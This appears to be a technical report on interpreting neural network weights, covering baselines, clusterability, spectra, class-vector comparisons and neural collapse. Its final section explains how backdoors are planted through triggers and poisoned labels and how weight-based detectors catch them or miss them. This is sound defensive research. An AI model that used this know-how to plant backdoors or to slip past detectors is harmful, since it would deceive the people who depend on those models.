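Skewness and kurtosis become more informative when each number in the distribution has a fixed meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a neuron's weight vector in a language model by the model's output matrix, giving one number for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. High kurtosis then means that the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The sign of the skewness shows whether the neuron mostly makes those tokens more likely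 (positive) or less likely (negative). The analyst still has to look at the individual numbers to find out which tokens they are.

### Four baselines

Four baselines are common, and each addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | architecture and starting distribution | The pattern was there before training. |
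| Shuffled entries | histogram of each layer | The sizes of the weights are enough to produce the pattern. |
| Random labels | architecture, training method and usually the inputs | Fitting any labels at all produces the pattern. |
| Other seeds | everything except the random choices | The pattern is an accident of one run. |

Companies rarely publish a model's initial weights, but an analyst who knows the initialisation method can draw new ones. The new weights are not quite equivalent to the originals, because a trained network keeps some connection to its own initial weights. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* found the best reordering of several trained networks, applied it to the same networks' initial weights, and averaged those. The result classified images better than chance, although none of the weights had been trained. *Are All Layers Created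 Equal?* (2019) tested the two baselines separately by resetting one layer of a trained network either to its own initial values or to new random ones, then measuring performance without retraining.

Random labels are a demanding baseline because they leave no rule to learn. If a coin toss decides whether each photograph is labelled "cat" or "dog", a network can fit the labels only by memorising them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, prove that such training still aligns the main directions of the weights with the main directions of variation in the images. Networks trained on random labels also learned later tasks faster than networks that started from scratch. A match between a layer's main directions and those of the data therefore reveals something about the images, but is not by itself evidence that the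 network has learned a rule about classes.

In comparisons between seeds, by contrast, the analyst hopes to find the same value again. If a statistic varies as much between seeds as between networks trained on different tasks, it can't identify the task. But a stable value doesn't prove that the networks learned the same rule, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with fifty equally accurate image classifiers.

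### Clusterability as a model case

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used several of these baselines on the same statistic. They wanted to know whether a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. They treat each neuron as a point and each weight, without its sign, as the strength of a connection between two points. An algorithm divides the neurons into twelve groups, and the quality of the division is

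n-cut = sum over groups of (connection strength leaving the group ÷ total connection strength of its neurons)

A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Dividing the n-cut by twelve, the number of groups, gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group. For fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so this share was about 86%.

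Training usually lowered the n-cut, but a change in the histogram alone could cause this. If most weights shrink to nearly zero and a few stay large, an algorithm can cut many weak connections while adding little to the n-cut, wherever those connections are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network fifty times and computed the n-cut of every shuffled copy. A network that has a lower n-cut than all fifty copies has a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02.

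In one test, the researchers used ten networks that had been trained on MNIST and pruned, meaning that the smallest 90% of their weights were set to zero. They divided each network's neurons into ten groups and compared the network with 320 shuffles. The average n-cut was 7.14 for the trained networks and 7.40 for their shuffles, and every network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its own shuffles. The effect is statistically very clear but small, since the share of connections leading outside a group was 71% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffles. The effect disappeared when the neurons were divided into two groups instead of ten.

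Comparing trained weights with the initial weights sometimes leads to the opposite conclusion from comparing them with shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that pushes small networks towards clusterability. Without pruning, this lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 (lower means more clusterable), but shuffled copies of these networks averaged 8.14. The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that would make almost any arrangement more clusterable, and the actual arrangement was less clusterable than a random one.

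The results also depend on the type of network and the data. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than nearly all of their 100 shuffles, but pruned small convolutional networks were not reliably more clusterable than theirs. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same method, found that every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, only one was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

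Shuffling a pruned network's weights also moves its zeros, so the trained network's greater clusterability might come only from which connections the pruning removed. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) tested this by shuffling only the non-zero weights. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained networks, so the positions of the zeros and the arrangement of the remaining weights both contribute.

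The most revealing comparison used images of random pixels with random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 such images learned nothing, and their training accuracy stayed at 10%. After pruning, their average n-cut was 9.34, against 9.33 for their shuffles. With 3,000 images and longer training, all ten networks trained without dropout (a technique that switches off random neurons during training) memorised every label. Their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffles, and each network had a lower n-cut than all of its own shuffles. Networks trained on real digits under similar conditions averaged 8.88.

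Networks therefore become clusterable when they fit their training data, whether or not the data follow a rule. A low n-cut can't be used to tell a learned generalisation from memorisation, even though it is lower than the n-cut of the initial weights and of the weights with their entries shuffled. Without the random data, Filan might reasonably have concluded from the low n-cut that the networks had found real structure in the digits.

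Filan and colleagues also tested whether the statistic reflects the task. They trained some networks to add two digits shown side by side, which should favour processing the two halves separately. Other networks learned to name a digit from two pictures of it. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as expected, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the naming networks. In another test, Filan and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines. They expected separate groups of neurons to handle the two kinds of image, giving a lower n-cut than for either kind alone, but the n-cut was between the values for the two kinds.

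### The spectrum of a random matrix

For the spectrum, mathematics provides a baseline without any shuffling. Suppose that a matrix W has N rows and M columns, with M no larger than N, and that its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Let q = M/N. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N in a large matrix fill the range

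from λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² to λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²

These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Within the range, their density at λ is

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ)

For a matrix of 2,048 by 512, q is 0.25 and √q is 0.5, so the eigenvalues lie between 0.25σ² and 2.25σ². If σ² is 1/2048, the singular values of W lie between 0.5 and 1.5. This threefold spread comes entirely from chance, so it is not evidence of structure.

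The law depends only on the variance of the entries, as long as extreme values are not too common, so it also applies to non-Gaussian entries and to a matrix that has been thoroughly shuffled. Values well above the upper edge are therefore evidence that the arrangement of the weights is not random.

Adding a rank-one signal of strength s to the random matrix means adding s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) prove in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* that, in large matrices, the signal raises the largest singular value only if s is above a critical strength. They had already proved the corresponding result for the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009), where they call the sudden change at the critical strength the BBP phase transition.

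With noise of variance 1/N, the critical strength is q^(1/4), or about 0.71 for the 2,048 by 512 matrix. Above it, the largest singular value is

√((1 + s²)(q + s²)) / s

The singular vectors have the same threshold. The table gives the values for this matrix in the limit of large size, including the cosine between each true signal direction and the computed one.

| Signal strength | Largest singular value | Cosine, 512-dimensional side | Cosine, 2,048-dimensional side |
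|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

This test can't detect a signal of strength 0.5, because the signal produces no outlier and the leading singular vectors are unrelated to it. A signal of strength 1 produces an outlier, but the leading singular vectors still mix signal with noise, so any interpretation of them partly reflects noise.

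The spectrum is still far more sensitive than the histogram. A signal of strength 2 adds less than 1% to the variance of the entries, too little to see in a plot, but its singular value is well above the edge at 1.5.

One strong signal can hide a weaker one if the analyst estimates the noise from the whole matrix. A signal of strength 20 would raise the variance of the entries by 78% and move the estimated edge from 1.5 to 2.0. A second signal of strength 1, at 1.58, would then look like part of the bulk, although it is a real outlier. Analysts can avoid this by fitting the noise level to the bulk alone.

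Subtracting the initial weights, if they are available, removes the original noise and may expose a signal below the threshold. The clean division into noise and a few signals is an idealisation, and some trained layers have heavy tails with no clear edge.

### A striking pattern from the architecture

A pattern can pass most of these comparisons without being a rule about any class. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers, including InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Each neuron in such a layer has a small grid of weights for every neuron in the previous layer, with one weight for each position in a patch of the image. They compressed each neuron's grids into one coloured picture, and the stripes appeared in nearly all of these pictures, so regular that the researchers first suspected a bug.

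A histogram would not have shown the stripes, because no individual weight was unusual. Random initial weights don't have these stripes, and shuffling a layer's weights would destroy them. The stripes also appeared in networks with different architectures, so they were not an accident of a single training run.

The striped networks reduce the size of the image representation by pooling after their last convolutions. The usual form, global average pooling, averages each neuron's output over the whole image, which discards the position of whatever the neuron detected. AlexNet, an older classifier without this step, has no stripes. When Petrov and colleagues removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1, ResNet50 and a simplified network, but not from VGG19. They hypothesise that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the pooling would otherwise erase.

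When the researchers rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. The networks therefore learned the banding, and it probably helps them, but it appears throughout the layer and does not distinguish a network that recognises dogs by their fur from one that recognises them by the grass behind them.

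## Comparing the output weights of different classes

Comparing class vectors is the most direct way to look for cross-class structure, since each vector belongs to a named class.

### From class vectors to a tree of classes

The analyst first subtracts the average of all the class vectors from each one, then computes the cosine between every pair. A clustering algorithm joins the two most similar classes, treats them as one group, and repeats this until all the classes belong to a single tree. The analyst then compares the tree with a known hierarchy, usually WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations.

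The subtraction is necessary because of how classifiers turn scores into probabilities. Most use the softmax function:

p_c = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / (sum over all classes k of exp(w_k·h + b_k))

Here h is the list of features that enters the output layer, w_c is the vector for class c, and b_c is the constant added for that class. Adding the same vector u to every class vector multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(u·h), so every probability stays the same, but the cosines between class vectors change, sometimes a great deal.

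Suppose that cat and dog share a component a, that car and lorry share a component v, and that each class also has a component of its own:

cat = a + c₁

dog = a + c₂

car = v + c₃

lorry = v + c₄

All six components have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The average class vector is ½a + ½v + ¼(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄). Its squared length and its dot product with each class vector are both ¾, so subtracting the average from every class vector lowers all their dot products by ¾. The dot product falls from 1 to ¼ for cat and dog, from 0 to −¾ for cat and car, and from 2 to 1¼ for any class vector with itself. Dividing by 1¼ gives a cosine of 0.2 for cat and dog and −0.6 for cat and car.

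| | Cat and dog | Cat and car |
|---|---|---|
| Original class vectors | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, plus a shared perpendicular vector of length 3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Either version after subtracting the average | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Four unrelated classes after subtracting the average | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Adding the shared vector makes the output weights for cats almost as similar to those for cars as to those for dogs, although the network's answers don't change. Subtracting the average of all the classes' output weights removes the shared vector and restores the difference between the two similarities.

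Subtracting the average class vector from each class vector makes the vectors sum to zero. If they are also equally long, the average cosine between different classes must be −1/(C−1), where C is the number of classes, which gives −0.33 for four classes. This holds however the classes are related, so only the spread of the cosines around their average is informative about those relationships.

A clustering algorithm will produce a tree from any numbers, even random ones. Four classes can form two pairs in only three ways, so a random pairing would match the true one a third of the time. With more classes, the analyst can shuffle the class names many times and count how often the shuffled tree fits WordNet as well as the original does.

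The scale of hidden neurons remains ambiguous after subtraction. If a single neuron supplies component a, tripling its outgoing weights and shrinking its incoming ones to compensate would raise the cosine after subtraction from 0.2 to 0.69 within both pairs. Cosines are therefore better for ranking the pairs in one network than as absolute measures of similarity.

The method often gives sensible results. *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers* applied a version of it to the thousand ImageNet classes of a trained ResNet-50. The classes closest to the Dungeness crab were other crabs, followed by seafood and then food in general, and the tree had recognisable clusters of mushrooms and big game. The article subtracted the average of each vector's own entries instead of the average class vector. This would not remove a vector that all classes share, but the effect may have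 been small. With softmax, cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent, the changes to the class vectors add up to zero at every step, so training does not build up a shared vector, and weight decay shrinks any that was present at the start.

### Why two classes look similar

Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, compared class vectors in eight image classifiers, each with the same hundred classes. They used the strongest similarities to link all the classes into a tree. For each link, they recorded the depth of the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes. A golden retriever and a garbage truck have little in common, so their most specific shared category, "whole", is only at depth 4. The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6 for the eight networks, and about 8.5 for trees built from WordNet itself. The paper gives no average depth for randomly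 linked classes, so it is unclear how far the networks are above chance.

In networks with deeper trees, a larger share of the mistakes was between classes identified as similar from their weights. This is some evidence that the similarities affect the networks' behaviour, although eight networks is a small sample for establishing a trend.

Some linked classes belong to different categories. One network linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them. Another linked robins with stages, possibly because both often appear against the sky and because some musical instruments look like branches. Filus and colleagues arrived at these explanations by finding the training images of one class that best matched the class vector of the other, and could not have inferred the sky or branches from the weights alone.

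### Neural collapse

Training often continues long after a network classifies all its training examples correctly. This can erase relations between classes from the output weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks in this way and studied the most accurate one for each combination of seven image datasets and three architectures. They describe four changes that happen together:

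- The features of all training examples in a class converge on the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The class vectors line up with the class averages.
- The network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the image's features.

They call this neural collapse. The third change partly justifies treating a class vector as a typical example of its class. Seddik and Tamaazousti derive a similar result for certain kinds of network in *Neural Networks Classify through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations*. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses output weights in place of the class averages.

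The second change is the problem for anyone comparing classes. Take C vectors of length 1 with the same cosine x between every pair. The squared length of their sum is

C + C(C − 1)x

If the weight vectors of C classes are scaled to length 1 and every pair has the same cosine x, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)x. This can't be negative, so x can't be lower than −1/(C−1). Papyan and colleagues found that the cosines between class vectors all move towards this limit, where the vectors are as far apart as equal angles allow. The limit is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand.

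For cat, dog, car and lorry, the limit is −1/3, the same value as for four unrelated classes. An analyst who finds −1/3 everywhere can't tell whether the classes never had anything in common or long training pushed them apart. Before collapse, the singular values in the example are √3, 1, 1 and 0 after subtraction, and the largest belongs to the contrast between animals and vehicles. After collapse, the three non-zero values are equal, so no contrast stands out and the spectrum can't be used to distinguish the two cases either.

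Equal angles between class vectors are poor evidence that a network treats all classes as equally different. Cats and dogs look alike, and earlier layers may still use the same fur detector for both. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) note in *Hypernym Bias* that trained classifiers confuse related classes more often than unrelated ones, whereas a network in the ideal collapsed state would be no more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a lorry.

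A network can lose this structure while becoming more accurate. In 18 of the 21 combinations Papyan and colleagues tested, accuracy on new images was higher at the end of training than when training errors first vanished, usually by less than a percentage point. An analyst could therefore easily find clearer relations between classes in the less accurate version of a network.

### When relations survive

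Malashin and colleagues tracked the relations between classes during training. They grouped the thousand ImageNet classes into animals, artefacts and everything else. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the data, but took 64 for random groups of the same sizes. This result agrees with the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which networks usually learn broad distinctions first.

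They then measured the distances between classes in the network's features and correlated them with distances in WordNet. In the upper layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the distances, so the decline means that the pattern itself became less like WordNet, and magnifying the distances would not reverse this.

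These measurements used features, so they required images. But Filus and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the depth of trees built from output weights alone. Someone with saved copies from several stages of training should therefore examine an early or middle one as well as the last. Companies that publish a model often release only the final weights, which are the most likely to have lost the relations.

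Even the final weights may be far from complete collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual, starting before training errors vanish and continuing long afterwards. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and a shorter run leaves more of the original relations between classes. The loss can also fall without collapse. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), a network with the usual loss and weight decay on its output layer can reduce the penalty by shrinking the class vectors and enlarging the features, without making the angles between the class vectors equal.

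The standard result also assumes that every class has the same number of training examples. When some classes are much rarer than others, the vectors of the rare classes can move closer together, an effect known as minority collapse. A high cosine between two rare classes may therefore reflect only their rarity. An analyst who has the class sizes can check for this by comparing the cosine with those of other pairs of equally rare classes.

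Finally, a layer with d features can hold at most d + 1 equally separated class vectors. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its output layer, so it can't separate a thousand classes equally. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalised version of neural collapse for such cases, in which the vectors spread out as evenly as they can. The angles between them must then differ, but the differences may come partly from the limited number of features, not just from relations between classes.

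### Comparing anatomy with scanners

Class vectors from different tasks can be compared as long as both output layers receive the same features. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses such comparisons to look for shortcuts in medical imaging, where a network may respond to the scanner that produced an image instead of the anatomy in it. Earlier work had shown that features often contain such information, and the paper tests whether the classifier uses it.

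The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to classify fetal ultrasound images as showing the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. They then froze the earlier layers and trained new output layers on the same features to predict the scanner, the hospital and other details. The scanner layer was right 77% of the time, so the features contained information about the scanner. But the cosines between the output weight vectors for anatomy and those for scanners were low, and the researchers concluded that the anatomy classifier made little use of the scanner information.

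Before computing the cosines, they projected the class vectors onto the directions in which the features vary most. They kept enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, with a minimum of 50. The projection removes parts of the weights that hardly affect the network's outputs, but it means the method needs images as well as weights.

To test whether the method could detect a shortcut, they built a biased dataset in which about 70% of the images of each body part came from one scanner. Femur and thorax shared a scanner, while head and abdomen each had their own. A balanced control set had 300 images for every combination of body part and scanner. The cosines between anatomy and scanner vectors stayed near zero with the balanced data and rose with the biased data. They rose much further in a network that learned both tasks at once. The networks' accuracy was about the same on both datasets,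 so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

The study presents this as confirmation of a shortcut, but also says that a high cosine does not show the direction of the dependence. In the biased data, a femur is a good predictor of the scanner. The scanner layer may therefore have learned to use anatomy, which would raise the cosine even if the anatomy classifier did not use scanner information. Testing the anatomy classifier on femur images from the other two scanners would help distinguish these explanations.

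Low cosines are also less reassuring than they seem. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how they vary together. The covariance between the scores of two class vectors w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀΣw₂

This can be large even when the vectors are perpendicular, because they may give weight to different features that usually occur together. Another weakness is that the study's baseline for unrelated tasks came from networks trained separately for each task. The features of such networks need not correspond, so the cosines might have been close to zero even for related tasks.

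The researchers also examined SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. Its output weights correlated moderately with those for cervical length, a standard clinical measure of the risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner. The correlation with birth weight was strong and looks medically plausible, but the researchers rightly dismiss it as meaningless because the new output layer could hardly predict birth weight.

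### Tokens as classes

In a language model, every token is a class. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens, but its output vectors have only 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,049 of them could be equally far apart. Complete neural collapse is therefore impossible, and the output vectors are more likely to preserve the relations between words.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for concepts such as "animal" in these vectors. They defined the animal vector as one that, when added to the model's final features, makes animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "parrot". Those odds depend on the difference between the two words' output vectors, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to that difference. Every animal word's output vector therefore has the same dot product with the animal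 vector. Park and colleagues used this to prove that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector, a pattern that Nava and Wyart later reproduced from word statistics.

Cosines depend on the scale of each feature, so they first had to choose a scale. They subtracted the average output vector and then whitened the result:

g(y) = S^(−1/2)(γ(y) − average of γ)

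Here γ(y) is the output vector of token y, and S is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Whitening rescales the space so that the vocabulary's output vectors vary equally in every direction.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 957 WordNet concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 80% of its words and tested it on the other 20%. The held-out words had about the predicted dot product with the vector, while random words had dot products close to zero. The steps between general and specific concepts were nearly perpendicular, as the proof requires. A later version of the paper reports similar results for LLaMA-3.

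Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that right angles of this kind are almost inevitable. They ran the same code on a set of emotions and found that the directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one might expect them to be opposite. They also found right angles when they filled the categories with random objects and when they used random, untrained output vectors.

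Their explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular. Choose any three tokens with whitened vectors a, b and c of length 1, and invent a category that contains them. If the category's vector is m = (a + b + c)/3, then

m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The difference between a member's vector and the invented category's vector is exactly perpendicular to the category's vector. Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors instead of the average in their example, which gives a dot product of −2, but the argument works with the average. In real models, tokens outnumber dimensions, so the result is only approximate. Random vectors in n dimensions have cosines of around 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma, so chance alone would still produce nearly right angles.

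This is a convincing objection to using the right angles as evidence of a learned hierarchy, but it does not invalidate the test on held-out words. If the output vectors were random, the held-out animal words would have dot products close to zero with a vector estimated from other animal words. Their dot products were not close to zero, which is good evidence that animal words share a component in Gemma's output weights.

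Nava and Wyart found cosines near zero for true pairs of general and specific concepts, but not for pairs in which they had shuffled the general concept. Random vectors would show the same difference, so this result does not answer Golechha and colleagues. In the invented example, replacing m with the average of three other tokens changes the cosine from 0 to −0.5. The difference comes from which words the categories share and requires no hierarchy in the weights.

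Their comparison of whole sets of leading directions is more persuasive because its conclusion held with and without whitening. Whitening and high dimensions alone also would not explain why the real words fit the predicted tree better than shuffled ones.

Angles also leave out the lengths of the vectors, which help to determine the model's answer. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking at regions instead. Each token has a region of the feature space in which its score w·h + b is the highest. Expanding the square shows that this is the token for which

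|h − w|² − |w|² − 2b

is smallest. The model therefore chooses the token with the nearest output vector, except that long vectors and large constants get a head start. The paper defines a concept as one region or a union of several, and infers from their positions and head starts whether one concept includes another.

It argues that the regions reveal knowledge that the output vectors alone can't. That seems too strong, since the vectors and constants fully determine the regions. But the regions do reflect the vectors' lengths, which cosines don't measure. Tripling the length of one class vector leaves its cosines with the others unchanged, but the network may then assign many more inputs to that class. Comparing cosines could therefore miss a backdoor that works by raising the score of a single class.

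## Detecting one rule that applies to every class, as a backdoor does

A backdoor is a rule that someone hides in a network. The attacker adds a mark, called the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a single target class. The network learns to assign the target class to any image that contains the trigger, but it classifies other images normally. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might recognise ordinary signs correctly but classify any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

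A backdoor's rule is a learned generalisation because it works on new images of every class. It is also convenient to study because researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly what the rule is, whereas nobody has that knowledge of the rules networks learn from ordinary photographs. Researchers can therefore train hundreds of networks with and without a backdoor and check whether a weight statistic differs between the two groups.

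### Why the target's weights rise

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what a backdoor should do to the output layer. Their argument starts from a single step of gradient descent. For a training example with final features h, the vector of class i changes as follows:

w_i ← w_i + η(y_i − p_i)h

Here y_i is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability the network gives class i. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for every other class. In most image classifiers the final features come from a ReLU, so no entry of h is negative. Each example therefore raises weights of the labelled class and lowers weights of all the others.

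In a clean network, training adds only the features of car photographs to the weight vector for "car". Suppose a backdoor has "car" as its target class and a sticker as its trigger. A photograph of a cat with the sticker has features h + Δ, where h is the features of the photograph without the sticker and Δ is the change the sticker causes. It still has most of the features of a cat, but its training label is "car", so the car vector gains the features of cats as well as those of the sticker. The same happens with every other class, so the average weight of the target class should be unusually high.

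The three-class example from the start of this report illustrates the effect if we add a sixth feature, "sticker", with a weight of 0 for every class. A photograph of a cat scores −1 for car, 3 for cat and 2 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of 1%, 72% and 27%. If the photograph has a sticker and is labelled "car", one training step on it raises the sum of the car weights by 2.96η and lowers the sums for cat and dog by 2.16η and 0.80η.

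This step also makes fur count towards "car", but training on clean photographs of cats soon lowers that weight again. It doesn't change the sticker weight, because those photographs contain no sticker. For a sticker to turn a cat into a car, the car score must rise from −1 to above 3, which requires a sticker weight of more than 4 if the other classes' sticker weights stay at 0. With a sticker weight of 5, the car weights add up to 6 instead of 1, while those of cat and dog still add up to 3 each, so the car class goes from the lowest average weight to the highest.

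The argument follows individual training steps and does not calculate where training ends, so it is not a proof. But it does explain why ordinary shared features leave no such mark. The cat vector gains a fur component from photographs of cats, and the dog vector gains one from photographs of dogs, but neither gains it from photographs of every class.

### Dixon's Q test

To find an unusually high average, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. They compute the average weight of each class and then

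Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose a network with eight classes has the averages −2.0, −1.6, −1.1, −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 3.0. The gap between the two highest averages is 2.9 and the full range is 5.0, so Q is 0.58. This exceeds 0.468, the published threshold for eight values at 90% confidence. The network therefore looks backdoored, and the class with an average of 3.0 is the suspected target.

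Q depends only on differences between classes, so adding the same vector to every class vector doesn't change it. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change it either. The published thresholds are less dependable because they are based on treating a clean network's averages as independent draws from a bell curve. Even if that assumption holds, up to one clean network in ten would fail the test by chance.

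Fields and colleagues tried the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by a US intelligence agency. The trigger in each backdoored network was either a small coloured polygon pasted onto the image or an Instagram filter, which changes the whole image. The attacks had poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data.

For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.492 cut false alarms to 1% but increased misses to 8%. These error rates are probably a little too low, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same networks they used to measure the errors. Where backdoors are rare, even a false alarm rate of a few per cent can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

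At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% for filter triggers, but its table gives 16.3%. The table is easier to believe because its other rows show that the test still missed 4.7% of these backdoors when it raised false alarms on 44.6% of the clean networks. The text also mentions that more of the filter networks had low Q values.

A high average might also result from class size, since poisoning adds training examples to the target class and a class with more examples could have larger weights. Fields and colleagues checked this with a collection of German traffic signs in which one class has 210 examples and another has 2,250. Clean networks had no notable outlier despite the imbalance, and in backdoored networks the target stood out whether it was the small class or the large one. In a larger test on the same signs, Q separated 40 backdoored networks from 20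 clean ones without error.

They also examined networks in which the attacker had retrained only part of a finished network. The target was a clear outlier in two face recognisers and two speech recognisers, but the test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. As in the speech networks, the target's average had risen and most of the others had fallen, but the target had started unusually low and was still not the highest. Comparing the network with its clean version would reveal the change, but the Q test uses only one network, so it can't account for the starting point.

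### Signs other than a high average

The average is only one of the places where a backdoor can show. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write out what the trigger has to achieve. For the target t to beat another class j on an image with the trigger, the following sum must be positive:

(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·Δ + (b_t − b_j)

The first term comes from the clean image and is normally negative when j is the true class, so the other two terms have to outweigh it. If the trigger changes the features a lot, training can give the target large weights in the direction of Δ. If Δ is small, large weights have little effect, and training may adjust only a few weights or raise the constant b_t instead.

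An analyst who looked only for a high average weight would have missed several backdoors. In a ResNet18 whose trigger was a faint picture blended into the image, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the largest constant of any class. In some PreactResNet18 networks, the target class had an unusually long tail of low weights, which lowers the average.

Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines up to 62 indicators computed from the output layer, including the mean, variance and length of each class vector, its constant, and its similarity to the other class vectors. It detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 0.95% of 210 clean ones. The Q test detected 64.08% and raised false alarms on 11.43%, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold separately for each architecture and dataset. On a larger collection, DFBScanner detected about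 the same share of backdoors, but its false-alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

That performance depends on known examples. The researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the indicators and thresholds, and the best version uses a different selection for each combination of architecture and dataset. The Q test with its published thresholds needs no other network. Much of the improvement may come from calibrating on known examples, and an analyst with a single network of an unfamiliar design can't count on it.

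A second paper from the same group, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), presents a more general method called HTell. The method feeds lists of random numbers into the last part of the network, called the head, and looks for a class that receives an unusually high probability. It goes slightly beyond reading weights because it runs the head, but it needs no images.

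When the head is a single layer, a short calculation shows how the method is related to the Q test. If every random number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score of class i is

½ · (sum of the entries of w_i) + b_i

A high average weight or a high constant raises this score. For networks whose final features can be negative, HTell draws the numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores for class i then have mean b_i and standard deviation σ|w_i|, so a long class vector stands out because its scores vary more, whatever the signs of its entries.

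HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 2.11% of 426 clean ones. It needs calibration, for which the researchers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. In their smaller comparison of methods, the Q test detected 57.8% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 15.5% of the clean networks.

### Where the assumptions fail

In their derivation, Fields and colleagues assume non-negative features, a trigger that sends inputs from every class to the same target, and an output layer that chooses between classes. The HTell experiments can be used to check the first assumption. In one of them, the researchers planted backdoors with eight patch triggers in five kinds of network. The table gives the share of backdoors that the Q test detected, followed by its false-alarm rate.

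| Network | Final features | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | non-negative | 100%, 10% | 100%, 0% |
| ResNet18 | non-negative | 97%, 0% | 100%, 10% |
| VGG16 | non-negative | 3%, 0% | 45%, 10% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | both signs | 59%, 10% | 78%, 5% |
| PreactResNet18 | both signs | 0%, 10% | 0%, 10% |

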